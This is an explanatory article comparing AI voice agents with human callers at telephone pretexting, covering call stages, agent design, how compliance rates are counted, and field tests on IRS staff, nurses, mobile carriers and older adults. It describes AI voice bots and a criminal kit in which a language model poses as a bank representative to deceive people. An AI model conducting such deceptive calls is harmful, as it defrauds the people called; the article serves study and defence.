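# How well AI voice agents can deceive people by telephone, compared with human callers

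## Telephone pretexting, AI voice agents and how success is counted

Telephone pretexting is the practice of calling someone under an invented identity to obtain information, money or access. Private investigators working for the computer company Hewlett-Packard posed as other people to get the telephone records of board members and journalists. After this became public, the US Congress made it a federal felony in December 2006 to obtain telephone records this way. Until recently, a pretext call required either a person or a recording that could not respond. Software can now hold the conversation, using a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to choose the words and a synthetic voice to speak them. Whether this software deceives people as often as human callers do depends heavily on what a study counts as success and which people it includes when calculating the success rate.

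### Terms

*Social engineering* means deceiving a person, rather than a machine, into giving up information, money or access. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes a narrow definition that covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, and a wider one that also covers unauthorized access and fraud. The wider definition fits telephone crime better, since many callers want a bank transfer or an account reset and never ask for a secret.

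*Pretexting* is social engineering that uses an invented identity and situation. *Social Engineering (security)*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, lists IT support technician and auditor as typical disguises. *Vishing*, or voice phishing, is social engineering by telephone or voice message. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, criminals may make these calls themselves, hire a call centre or use robocalls, so the term covers both human and automated callers.

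### The stages of a pretext call

Most pretext calls follow a rough order, though callers skip or merge steps. Research comes first. The caller looks up the target's name, employer and colleagues, often on public websites, so that the story will fit. Some attackers also prepare the ground. Google Cloud describes a group, which its analysts track as UNC3753, that sends short e-mails about an invoice, with no link and no harmful attachment. The analysts think the e-mails serve to make the recipient worry about security, so that a later call from the supposed IT help desk seems welcome. (A *help desk* is the staff who reset passwords and restore access, often by telephone. Attackers impersonate it, and they also call it.)

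Callers claim an identity and give a reason for calling. *SCRIPTMIND (2026)*, a study of scam detection, used a staged five-part scam in which the caller explains that investigators are holding recorded telephone interviews with suspected victims. This explains the call and presents the listener as someone the authorities want to help. Callers then ask the listener to provide a code, make a payment, reset a password or visit a website.

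The target may then become suspicious and ask something only a real colleague would know, or propose a *callback*, hanging up and ringing the person the caller claims to be on a number already on file. A callback is one kind of *out-of-band check*, which confirms a request through a channel the caller did not choose. The caller has to resolve these doubts on the spot or the attempt fails. The last stage is the exit. A caller who ends the call normally gains time, because the target has no reason to report anything.

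### Recordings, cloned voices and AI voice agents

A recorded message can handle every stage of a pretext call except answering the recipient's doubts. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues describe sending prerecorded messages to 3,000 work telephones at Arizona State University in 2017. Recipients heard a story about taxes or pay, and those who pressed 1 to continue were asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. Some messages used a computer-generated voice and others a human one.

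A *voice clone* is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. A human caller can use one and still choose every word. Google Cloud reports an exercise of this general kind from late 2023, in which a *red team* (testers who attack an organisation with its permission) from its security firm Mandiant used AI voice spoofing to get into a client's network.

An *AI voice agent* holds a spoken conversation by itself, using a language model to decide what to say. Its voice may be cloned or stock. A human caller can also use a synthetic voice, so a report of "AI phone fraud" may describe a cloned voice, an agent or both.

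### How a voice agent holds a conversation

The common design for an AI voice agent chains three programs: one turns the other person's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Engineers can replace any of the three without changing the others. But each stage waits for the one before, so the delays add up, as *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems (2026)* explains. The chain also needs a turn detector, a small program that estimates whether the other person has finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026), drawing on their work at OpenAI, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the agent cuts the speaker off if the detector triggers too soon and feels slow to reply if it triggers too late.

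Newer models take in and produce sound directly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes this change in the company's own products. The original ChatGPT Voice was a chain of separate models, and its successor used a single model to listen and speak but still waited for silence before replying. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it listens while it speaks, and it passes harder questions to a larger model in the background. That September, OpenAI opened it to outside developers, with support for telephone calls, according to the company's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

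Delay matters because people in conversation are used to almost none. Across ten languages, the most common gap between one speaker and the next is between 0 and 200 milliseconds. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and compares it with the delays of three agents. Two chained agents and GPT-Live each negotiated freight rates in 77 calls with a program that played a trucking company's recorded lines. The median wait for a real answer was 2.6 and 3.1 seconds with the chained agents and 2.4 seconds with GPT-Live. One answer in twenty took more than 4.5 seconds. By its own timestamps, GPT-Live needed only 0.8 seconds, and most of the remaining wait was the time the audio took to travel through OpenAI's service and back. Delays could differ in real use, because the test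 left out the telephone network, which would add delay, and used default settings, which a builder could tune.

Some of the agents' turn-taking errors did more damage than a pause. People say "ok" or "uh-huh" just to show that they are listening. In a separate set of calls, the chained agents nearly always stopped talking when they heard this, and in 5 of 30 calls they took an "ok" as consent and registered a deal. GPT-Live never registered a deal this way in 15 calls. The chained agents also misheard about 13% of the sums of money mentioned, against about 3% for GPT-Live. An agent trying to obtain an account number would have the same difficulty hearing it correctly.

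It is less clear whether pauses reveal that a caller is a machine. In *Can You Tell It's AI? (2026)*, listeners tried to sort 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls into human and synthetic. They relied on hesitations, pauses and tone, and did worse than chance. But they never had to wait three seconds for a caller to answer their own question, so we can infer little from this result about live calls.

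### What a success rate is a share of

The *compliance rate* is the share of targets who do what the caller asks, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which targets were counted. Suppose a caller dials 1,000 numbers, 200 people answer, 40 stay on the line long enough to hear the request, and 10 comply. The compliance rate can correctly be given as 1% of numbers dialled, 5% of people who answered, or 25% of people who heard the request. A criminal working out the cost of a campaign needs the 1% figure, while an employer who wants to know how staff respond to a caller's request needs the 25% figure.

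The last rate can mislead when an AI agent is compared with a *human baseline*, the result that human callers obtain in the same or a comparable test. Suppose an AI agent also dials 1,000 numbers and reaches 200 people, but most hang up because of its awkward opening. Only 20 stay, and 8 of those comply. Its rate among those who stayed is 40%, higher than the human caller's 25%, although it deceived fewer people. The people who stayed despite the awkward opening were probably more trusting to begin with.

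Survey researchers have the same problem and have written rules for it. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), the handbook of the American pollsters' association, gives six response rates, from lowest to highest, which differ in how they treat partial interviews and people who may not have been eligible. NORC's *Response rate transparency in panels*, from a US survey organisation, objects to pollsters who report a 60% response rate because 60% of their existing panel members completed a questionnaire. In its example, only 10% of people joined the panel, 60% of those filled in a profile, 30% of those remained and 60% of those completed the questionnaire, which gives an overall response rate of about 1%.

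What counts as complying moves the figure too. The 3,000 calls by Tu and colleagues yield four different rates:

| What counts as success | People | Share of 3,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed 1 to continue | 256 | 8.5% |
| Entered at least one digit when asked for the Social Security number | 148 | 4.9% |
| Entered a digit and did not later say they were unconvinced | 111 | 3.7% |
| Said afterwards that the scam had convinced them | 35 | 1.2% |

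The researchers preferred the third. The last is the strictest, but it leaves out everyone who fell for the message and then declined to answer survey questions about it. Most of the calls reached voicemail, so all of these rates would be higher if they counted only people who heard the message.

### Field tests, role-play and stated intentions

In a *field test* the targets do not know they are being tested. Their behaviour is real, which makes this the best kind of evidence, but ethical limits and chance events still affect the result. Tu and colleagues did not record which digits people pressed, and a few recipients said they had entered false ones. The calls also asked for only four of the number's nine digits. Both features probably raised the measured success rate, while others lowered it. The university's personnel department refused the use of its name, so some calls used an invented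 one, "W-2 Administration", after a US tax form. Within five hours of the first call the journalism school had e-mailed a warning to its staff, though its telephones made up less than 2% of the sample.

In a *role-play study*, volunteers act a part and protect invented data. They lose nothing by giving the data away and, having agreed to take the call, have little reason to hang up, so the success rates are probably inflated. They should be compared with the 25% in the invented campaign, not the 1%. However, people who know they are in an experiment may be watching for a trick, which would lower the rates. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested an AI voice agent named ViKing on volunteers playing employees of a fictitious company. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, they warn that their results "cannot be directly extrapolated to the real world".

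*Stated intention* is what people say they would do. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave each of 4,100 US adults one recording or transcript and asked whether they would comply with the caller. For the scam calls, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure", according to the team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. Counting "unsure" raises the figure. People may also overestimate their own caution, and a recording cannot press a hesitant listener or answer an objection, both of which would lower it. Stated intention probably overstates a campaign's success per number dialled and may understate a skilled caller's success with people who stay on the line, but the survey did not test either guess.

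### A confidence interval for a compliance rate

Even an unbiased test produces a slightly different rate each time, because who picks up varies by chance. A 95% confidence interval shows that uncertainty. If researchers repeated a test many times and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook formula takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts a margin. It works badly for small samples and for rates near zero, which are common in this field. In one of the ten groups in the Arizona test, 2 of 300 people met the researchers' preferred measure of success, and the textbook interval for that group begins below zero, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. With $\hat p$ as the observed rate, $n$ as the number of people and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

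$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the human caller in the invented campaign, 10 of the 40 people who stayed on the line complied, so $\hat p = 0.25$ and $n = 40$. The numerator is 0.298 ± 0.143 and the denominator is 1.096, which gives an interval from 14% to 40%. For the AI agent, 8 out of 20 complied, which gives an interval from 22% to 61%. The intervals overlap widely, so these calls don't show that either caller was better with people who stayed on the line.

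The interval accounts only for chance. It does not correct for volunteers with nothing to lose or for false digits. The formula also assumes that calls are independent, but calls by the same person are not. If one skilled caller made all 40 human calls, the uncertainty about human callers in general is wider than 14% to 40%.

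## Four views of how AI callers compare with human callers

People who study telephone fraud, test companies' defences or investigate breaches hold four main views of AI callers. Some think the software already persuades about as well as a person. Others think its low price matters more than its skill, because a mediocre caller that costs almost nothing can ring everyone. Reporters and investigators who follow the largest breaches mostly attribute them to skilled people. Still others think it hardly matters whether the caller is a person or software, because a company with weak identity checks will let in both. Some people hold two of these views.

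### AI callers already persuade about as well as people

In July 2026 Heiding and colleagues reported that listeners rated the best AI voices about as highly as human callers, and sometimes slightly higher. They also found that a caller's persuasiveness was the strongest predictor of compliance. These findings make the basic case for parity: if people comply because a caller is persuasive, and software can be as persuasive as a person, then software should get the same results. But the listeners heard recordings rather than talking to the caller.

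*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) describes a test in which phishing e-mails by AI and by human experts each had a 54% click rate, compared with 12% for the control group's e-mails. Equal results in writing don't guarantee equal results on the telephone, though, because a caller may also have to answer questions.

Perry Carpenter and Lisa Flynn built an AI caller that narrowly lost to two experienced people in a contest of live calls at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024. Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, still answers "DEFINITELY" when asking whether such a bot can perform like an experienced social engineer. In Carpenter's account, the people who picked up treated the bot like any other caller, and the human team won because its cover story let it get the most valuable information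 early. Carpenter considers the defeat easy to fix because a builder can write a better story into the bot's instructions. This account calls for some caution because Carpenter helped build the bot and was writing for KnowBe4, which sells security training.

Stephanie Carruthers, one of the human opponents, tests companies' defences for IBM. She reached a similar opinion and had less reason to overstate the AI's ability. Kosinski's *Scam (increasingly) likely* reports that she expected an easy win and was alarmed when she heard the bot at work. She guesses that AI would overtake people at some point if the contest ran every year. A later DEF CON event, described in DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, set AI callers against each other, so it could not show whether she was right.

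### The danger is cheap volume

Heiding and colleagues place the risk "in the economics of automation". They do not themselves conclude that persuasive skill is the main danger, and say only that they cannot rule out superhuman persuasion by future systems. Software can hold many conversations at once, whereas a human caller can hold only one and expects to earn something for it.

A little arithmetic shows why a caller need not be good to be dangerous. If a call succeeds with probability $p$, brings in $g$ when it does and costs $c$, the expected profit per call is

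$$pg - c$$

In an invented example, a human caller succeeds on 4% of calls and costs $5 a call, while an AI agent succeeds on 1% and costs 20 cents a call. If they target households and each success brings in $100, the human caller loses $1 per call on average and the AI agent makes 80 cents. A caller who succeeds less often can therefore be more profitable when each victim has little to steal.

Automation may also make the callers harder to catch. JC Carruthers runs the DEF CON telephone contest with Stephanie Carruthers and was her partner against the bot. In *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks* (McKay, 2024), JC Carruthers said that investigators can find scam call centres and get them closed only because the centres have a physical footprint. An AI operation would not need a building full of telemarketers. JPMorganChase says in *AI is making social engineering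 easier than ever* (2026) that widely available tools now do what once took specialised expertise. If so, the number of criminals could grow along with the number of calls each one makes.

Fred Heiding's team estimates that human callers are unprofitable at US wages, but criminals can hire in lower-wage countries, which weakens the cost argument. Heiding acknowledged this in an online comment, writing that a worker in the Philippines earning about two dollars an hour would still be more profitable than AI voice models, though he expects that to change in the coming years. For phishing e-mails, he wrote, AI is already more cost-efficient than scammers in lower-income countries.

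### Skilled people still do the serious damage

In 2026 a hacker stole personal data on more than six million people from the Dutch telecoms company Odido after deceiving a support agent by telephone. Troy Hunt, who runs the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned, said of the case on 7 September: "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions*, makes the broader claim that the top voice-phishing hackers do not use AI, despite what marketing suggests. Whittaker, a journalist, has covered such attacks for years and has heard from hacking groups about how they choose and approach victims. He does not rule out that AI helps less skilled hackers get started.

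In CyberScoop's *The phone call is the new phishing email* (2026), Jurgen Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, explains that these calls take time and a talent for impersonation, especially when the target is a help desk, so attackers make them when they expect a large return. This is a reason specialists might still prefer to do the talking themselves. The formula above also favors the human caller when the return is large. If a success is worth a million dollars, the invented human caller's 4% success rate makes each call worth 40,000 dollars, while the AI agent's 1% makes it worth only 10,000, and a few dollars' difference in cost is trivial. An attacker who may get only one or two calls before staff become suspicious would choose the better caller.

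Criminal groups also still manage human staff. Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* describes criminal software with one workspace for callers and another for the managers who sign them up, assign them to phishing sites and monitor their activity. Hackread's *ShinyHunters Target 100+ Firms Using Phone Calls to Bypass SSO Security* reports that the security firm Silent Push found real people making the calls in a campaign against more than 100 large organisations. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

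Fully automated criminal calls do exist. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Group-IB examined a kit in which a language model poses as a bank representative and conducts the entire conversation. We can't infer from the kit's existence how many criminals use it or how much they steal with it. A fake bank representative is more likely to be calling the bank's customers than a corporate help desk, so the discovery supports the worry about volume more than it contradicts Whittaker.

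### Weak checks let in either kind of caller

In July 2025 the household-goods company Clorox sued Cognizant, which staffed its help desk, over a cyberattack in 2023. *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports Clorox's claim that the caller asked for credentials and the help desk provided them, without any "elaborate ploy". According to The Record, Clorox also claims that the staff asked no authentication questions. Cognizant rejects the blame and says Clorox hired it for limited help-desk services, not to manage cybersecurity. If Clorox's account is right, even a bot with little acting ability and an unnatural voice could have obtained the credentials.

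Much official and professional advice rests on similar reasoning. After hackers attacked the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods in 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued recommendations in *Incidents impacting retailers*, by two of its senior staff, Ellison and Whitehouse. The centre told firms to reassess how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, according to the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks*. *Hackers Are Calling* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, recommends that checks before a reset be as rigorous as those before a wire transfer. This advice applies whether the caller is a human or an AI. Kutscher claims more generally that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from "fundamental human and systemic failures".

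Daniel Imber (2026), in *Your Service Desk Agents Can't Out-Talk an AI*, thinks AI does make scam calls harder to defend against. For years the person answering the phone was a safeguard, because trained staff might notice a caller who broke the normal process or didn't sound right. If an attacker can reproduce a colleague's voice and answer questions naturally, Imber argues, companies are asking their staff to be "human deepfake detectors". The listening experiment in *Can You Tell It's AI?* gives this some support, since the cues that people relied on no longer matched what synthetic voices can do.

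Imber writes for Specops, and the article recommends the company's software, which blocks a password reset until the user has proved their identity. Still, people who blame weak checks would choose the same kind of remedy, which doesn't rely on staff judging callers by how they sound. The remaining dispute is over how much protection that judgement ever gave. Stephanie Carruthers told Kosinski that her team had succeeded every time a client asked them to talk its help desk into resetting a password. If her experience is typical, AI is removing a defence that rarely stopped skilled callers. It may have stopped many clumsy ones, though, and AI would help those callers most.

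### Which views are compatible

Most of these positions can be true together. Heiding and his colleagues believe both that the best AI voices rival human ones and that volume is the greater danger. These beliefs are compatible because equal skill would make cheap calls more profitable. Skilled human callers could also continue to succeed alongside large numbers of cheap AI calls if the two target different victims, with software calling households and people calling the help desks of large companies.

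The main conflict is between parity and the claim that skilled people still have an edge. In the invented example, the human caller was the better choice against the rich target only because of a higher success rate. If both callers succeeded 4% of the time, there would be no reason to pay for the human. So if AI agents already match specialists on difficult calls, criminals who still employ people are spending more than they need to. This may be partly due to delay, as Heiding has written that it is "just a matter of time" before scammers make full use of AI. It may also be partly because an AI voice can match an ordinary human caller in a survey without matching an expert who is talking to a wary help desk.

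The argument about weak checks is easiest to defend where there are no checks, and harder where staff usually follow the rules. Suppose a help desk wrongly resets a password in 1 of every 200 fraudulent calls. An attacker who makes 10 calls has about a 5% chance of getting in, and one whose software makes 500 has about a 92% chance, if the calls are independent and nobody notices the pattern. A real help desk probably would notice, but the attacker could spread the 500 calls over 500 similar companies, attract less attention and be just as likely to get in somewhere. So the number of calls matters even if an AI agent and a person are equally likely to succeed on any one call.

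### Five questions in dispute

The four views disagree about how often calls succeed, how much the voice contributes, what a call costs, who is calling in practice, and whether existing defences also work against AI callers.

Success per call is the most direct measure of whether AI callers match human callers, but the result depends on which humans they are compared with. Whittaker and Kutscher could accept that an AI agent equals an average scammer and still deny that it equals the specialists who breach large companies. Carpenter's evidence from live calls comes from one contest.

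Imber and JPMorgan Chase treat realistic voices as a large part of the threat, but Carpenter credits the human team's victory to its story, and Clorox says the caller in its case barely needed one. If a call's success depends mostly on the story, better speech synthesis will add little to the danger, and better language models will add more. Research has been slow to settle the point, partly because, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* notes, studies of why people fall for scams and studies of fake audio have largely developed separately.

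People disagree about which human caller to use when comparing costs. An AI agent that costs less than an American caller may not cost less than someone earning two dollars an hour. The price of the software is also hard to estimate. Carpenter built the 2024 bot from commercial services that cost at most 20 dollars a month each, but a criminal also has to pay for development, telephone time and failed calls.

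Accounts written within two months of each other disagree about who makes the calls. After callers targeted hedge funds in the summer of 2026, Randall (2026) wrote in *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* that AI was "supercharging" the hackers' established methods, but gave no evidence that AI had played a part in those calls. JPMorgan Chase also linked the recent attacks to voice cloning. Whittaker wrote in late September that the leading groups do not use AI. Some of the disagreement may be over wording, since the bank may count a person speaking through a cloned voice as an AI attack and Whittaker may not.

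Some defences against human callers should carry over easily to AI callers. A callback, for example, reaches the real employee whether a person or a program made the first call. Training staff to refuse any request that skips the normal procedure might also work, but training them to notice an odd voice may not. Brian McDonald of Mutare, which sells protection against unwanted calls, told Randall that awareness training alone is no longer enough, and wants technical controls that keep malicious callers from reaching staff. Such filters would probably help most against mass calling and least against one patient caller who has studied the company.

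## How often human callers succeed

In field tests, the share of people who did what a human caller asked ranged from about one in nine to nearly everyone. The callers, most of whom were not professional deceivers, posed as help-desk staff, doctors, mobile phone customers and government agents. Their success rates are the baseline for comparing AI callers with humans, but vary widely by place, request and year.

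### Three tests at the US tax agency

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), tested IRS employees with nearly the same pretext call in 2001, 2004 and 2007. The IRS is the only organisation here that was tested this way three times. Each time, the caller asked employees to change a password to one the caller suggested. In 2004 and 2007, the caller claimed to be from the computer help desk and to need help with a network problem. In 2001, 71 of 100 employees agreed, compared with 35 of 100 in 2004 and 61 of 102 in 2007.

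TIGTA's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005) describes the second test, for which the auditors chose 100 people from 68,083 employees who had network access and worked outside the computing and security departments. The sample was "judgmental", meaning that the auditors picked the people themselves instead of drawing them at random. They wanted a group comparable with the one from 2001 and small enough to call within a day or two. They told one senior official beforehand and asked for help keeping the test a surprise.

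The 35 people who complied gave several reasons. Some did not know about social engineering or the password rules. Some wanted to help once they heard that the help desk was calling. Others were having network problems, so the call seemed genuine. Even checking did not stop some employees from complying. A few doubted the caller and looked for the name in the agency's address book, but changed the password even though the name was fictitious and not listed. Others hesitated and asked their managers, who told them to go ahead. Some people admitted afterwards that they had known they were not supposed to share a password.

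TIGTA described the fall from 71 to 35 as an improvement of about 50%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If both samples had been random, its 95% interval would run from 23 to 49 percentage points. The cause is less clear. The IRS had held a Computer Security Awareness Week from 29 November to 3 December 2004, and the auditors made their calls that December, so the rules may have been unusually fresh in people's minds. The auditors also had no comparison group that had missed the awareness campaign.

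By 2007 most of the improvement had gone. Callers persuaded 61 people, or 60% of a group of employees that included managers and a contractor, according to TIGTA's (2007) summary for Congress of that year's report, *Employees Continue To Be Susceptible*. In CBS News' *Official*, the inspector general, J. Russell George, called the result "especially disturbing" because the agency had taken many steps to warn its staff of the danger.

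Only eight of the 102 employees contacted the inspector general's office or IRS security to check whether the call was genuine. Since 41 employees did not comply, at least 33 refused without telling either office. The reporting rate matters to an attacker as much as the compliance rate does, because an unreported refusal leaves the attacker free to try the next person. If each employee independently had an 8% chance of raising the alarm, the 2007 rate, there would be about a 44% chance that nobody would raise it in ten calls. Even at the 2004 compliance rate, the lowest of the three, ten calls would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one changed password.

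A test of about 100 people, using one script in one short period, cannot establish how many IRS workers a caller could deceive. The Senate Finance Committee's press memorandum *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS* nevertheless multiplied the 2007 rate of 60% by the agency's 100,000 employees and contractors and concluded that almost 60,000 of them were susceptible to hackers. The same calculation gives 35,000 with the 2004 rate and 71,000 with the 2001 rate. The IRS agreed to run a more extensive test of its own in fiscal 2008, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA* (2007).

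### Doctors' orders by telephone

The best-known field test of a telephone pretext is an experiment on hospital nurses that the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966. A man telephoned the ward, gave the name of a doctor the nurse had never met, and told the nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules did not allow doctors to prescribe by telephone. The pills were harmless, and 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give them before an observer stepped in.

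The researchers also described the situation to 33 other nurses, and 31 said they would not comply, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. Those answers implied a success rate of about 6%, but the actual calls succeeded 95% of the time. The University of Twente reports that 40% of the employees approached at a Dutch university installed software for a stranger on the telephone, although everyone interviewed beforehand had ruled it out. In both cases people greatly underestimated how readily they or their colleagues would comply, which is a good reason to distrust stated intentions as a measure of what any caller, human or AI, can achieve.

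The nurses explained afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone despite the rule against it, and became seriously annoyed when a nurse did not obey. According to Simply Psychology, about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the excessive dose but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, while the others had not noticed it.

In a 1977 replication by Rank and Jacobson, only 2 of 18 nurses obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of study notes. The caller again ordered an overdose, but of Valium, which the nurses knew well, and they could talk to colleagues, as on a normal shift. The caller also used the name of a real physician they knew. This probably does not explain the drop in obedience, since a familiar name seems likely to make an order more convincing. Knowing the drug or being able to ask a colleague could each explain it, but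 the experiment changed both at once. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the studies.

Small samples cannot account for the difference between the two results, because the 95% intervals do not overlap: 78% to 99% for the first experiment and 3% to 33% for the second. Either study alone would give a misleading picture of how nurses respond to a false order.

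### Requests to move a phone number

In a SIM swap, a mobile carrier moves a customer's number to a different SIM card. An attacker who arranges this receives the victim's calls and text messages, including the one-time codes that banks and websites send. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton (2020) tested how hard it was to get a SIM swap by telephone. They opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five US carriers, and used each for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, their research assistants called customer service, said the old SIM card seemed faulty and asked to move the number to a new one.

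The researchers deliberately simulated weak attackers, who knew only what an outsider could easily find out or arrange, starting with the customer's name and number. When the callers could not answer a security question, they said they had forgotten or gave a wrong answer, and kept going. They used no persuasion beyond this persistence. The researchers therefore regard their results as a lower limit on what real attackers could do.

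The callers got the number moved in 39 of the 50 calls. All 30 calls to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon succeeded, along with 6 of 10 to Tracfone and 3 of 10 to US Mobile. At the three large carriers, the caller eventually gave a correct answer to a question about recent calls or payments, and the representative followed the procedure. An outsider could have arranged to know those answers, so the procedure was at fault, and the representative may have done nothing wrong. At the two smaller carriers, the callers never passed a check, but in nine calls the representative moved the number without authenticating them.

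Only those nine calls resemble the password changes at the IRS, where a person set aside a rule. They make up 45% of the 20 calls to the smaller carriers. Some representatives also helped callers who were failing. One at AT&T let the caller keep guessing a date on the account and said whether each guess was closer.

The ten calls to each carrier were not fully independent trials either, because all of a carrier's representatives work under the same policy. The thirty successes in thirty calls are therefore closer to three findings about companies than to thirty findings about people. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers, so the same calls might fail there now. Lee and colleagues also tested one contract account at each of the three large carriers and found tentative signs of stricter checks at some of them.

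### A false government agency and older adults

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) studied people at home, who had no obligation to help a caller, unlike the people at work in the earlier tests. The 644 participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area, and their average age was 85.6. In late 2021 they received letters, and some also received e-mails, from an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force". A human agent then tried twice to telephone each of them. The agent said that suspicious activity on the person's file was affecting their Social Security and Medicare benefits, and asked whether the activity was authorised.

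An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers did not ask for separate consent, so the participants did not know that this was a test. Over two rounds of calls 186 people answered. Another 17 rang the number printed in the letter. The researchers sorted everyone into three groups:

- 441 people (68.5%) neither answered nor rang.
- 97 people (15.1%) spoke to the agent but were sceptical, for example by asking what the agency was or refusing to cooperate, and gave nothing away.
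- 106 people (16.4%) "converted".

About one person in six counted as a conversion. This broad category includes people who gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, people who confirmed that they had not changed their account or address, and people who merely took the call without voicing doubt. About 12% of all participants shared personal information, and close to 5% gave the four digits.

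The success rate depends even more on which people are counted. Of the 186 people who answered the telephone, 94 (51%) converted. Of the 17 who rang the number themselves, 12 (71%) converted. They had already read the letter and decided to act on it, so they were probably the most trusting to begin with.

By the strictest measure, the human agent did only slightly better per person contacted than the recorded messages in the Arizona State University test, which had a 3.7% success rate by the researchers' preferred count. The comparison is loose because the Chicago participants were much older and had received letters first, but it suggests that human callers lose most of their advantage when two thirds of people never come to the phone.

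Yu and colleagues believe that real criminals would do better than their agent, because criminals name real agencies and put pressure on the listener. They also expect that having mostly white and well-educated participants lowered the rate. However, the participants had taken part in annual assessments by a medical centre for years, which could have raised the rate, because people who agree to that may be more willing than most to cooperate with an official-sounding caller.

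### Contests and professional testers

Since 2010, contestants at the DEF CON hacker conference have telephoned real companies in front of an audience to try to extract information. The contests show what prepared callers can do, but they do not measure how often people comply. Contestants research a company beforehand, then score points for obtaining items on a list, such as which web browser the staff use. They can call several people at the company, and one friendly employee may supply many of the points. The organisers forbid requests for passwords, so a high score mostly reflects answers to questions that sound harmless. The scores can rank callers who face the same rules, as they did when Carpenter and Flynn's bot competed against a human team in 2024, but they cannot be compared with the 35% or 71% from the IRS.

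Professional testers also quote high success rates. Stephanie Carruthers's perfect record against clients' help desks may well be accurate, but comparing it with other results would require the number of calls, the number of employees who refused before one complied, and the definition of success. Testers who keep calling until someone complies can get into every company even if only a modest share of their calls succeed.

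### The results side by side

The intervals below use the Wilson formula and account only for random variation. The IRS intervals would apply to the agency's whole workforce only if the auditors had chosen their samples at random.

| Caller posed as | Target | Request | Complied | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester seeking a password change | IRS staff, 2001 | Change password to one the caller suggests | 71 of 100 people called | 71% | 61–79% |
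| IT help desk | IRS staff, 2004 | Same, and give user name | 35 of 100 people called | 35% | 26–45% |
| IT help desk | IRS staff, 2007 | Same, and give user name | 61 of 102 people called | 60% | 50–69% |
| Unknown doctor | Nurses, 1966 | Give too much of an unfamiliar drug | 21 of 22 nurses | 95% | 78–99% |
| Known doctor | Nurses, 1977 | Give too much of a familiar drug | 2 of 18 nurses | 11% | 3–33% |
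| Customer | Three large carriers, 2019 | Move number to a new SIM card | 30 of 30 calls | 100% | 89–100% |
| Customer | Two smaller carriers, 2019 | Move number to a new SIM card | 9 of 20 calls | 45% | 26–66% |
| Government agent | Older adults, 2021 | Discuss and confirm account details | 106 of 644 people contacted | 16% | 14–20% |
| Government agent | Older adults who answered, 2021 | Discuss and confirm account details | 94 of 186 people | 51% | 43–58% |

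### Why the rates differ so much

The seriousness of a request does little to explain how often it succeeds. Nearly all of Hofling's nurses were ready to give a patient twice the maximum dose, whereas only about one in twenty of the Chicago participants gave away four digits. The successful requests all resembled ordinary work. Doctors gave orders by telephone, help desks ask people to change passwords, and customers replace faulty SIM cards, so the person on the other end could comply by doing a familiar task. A pensioner has no such routine for discussing a file with an agency that has never contacted them before.

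The caller's claimed identity seems to matter mainly because of the relationship it implies with the person called. Hofling's nurses complied although they had never heard of the doctor, and some IRS staff complied even after looking for the caller's name and failing to find it. A doctor can make trouble for a nurse who refuses, and a help desk can leave an employee with a broken computer. The invented retirement agency relied on fear of losing benefits, but it had no existing relationship with the people it called, and about half of those who answered became suspicious or refused. A real agency's name might have worked better.

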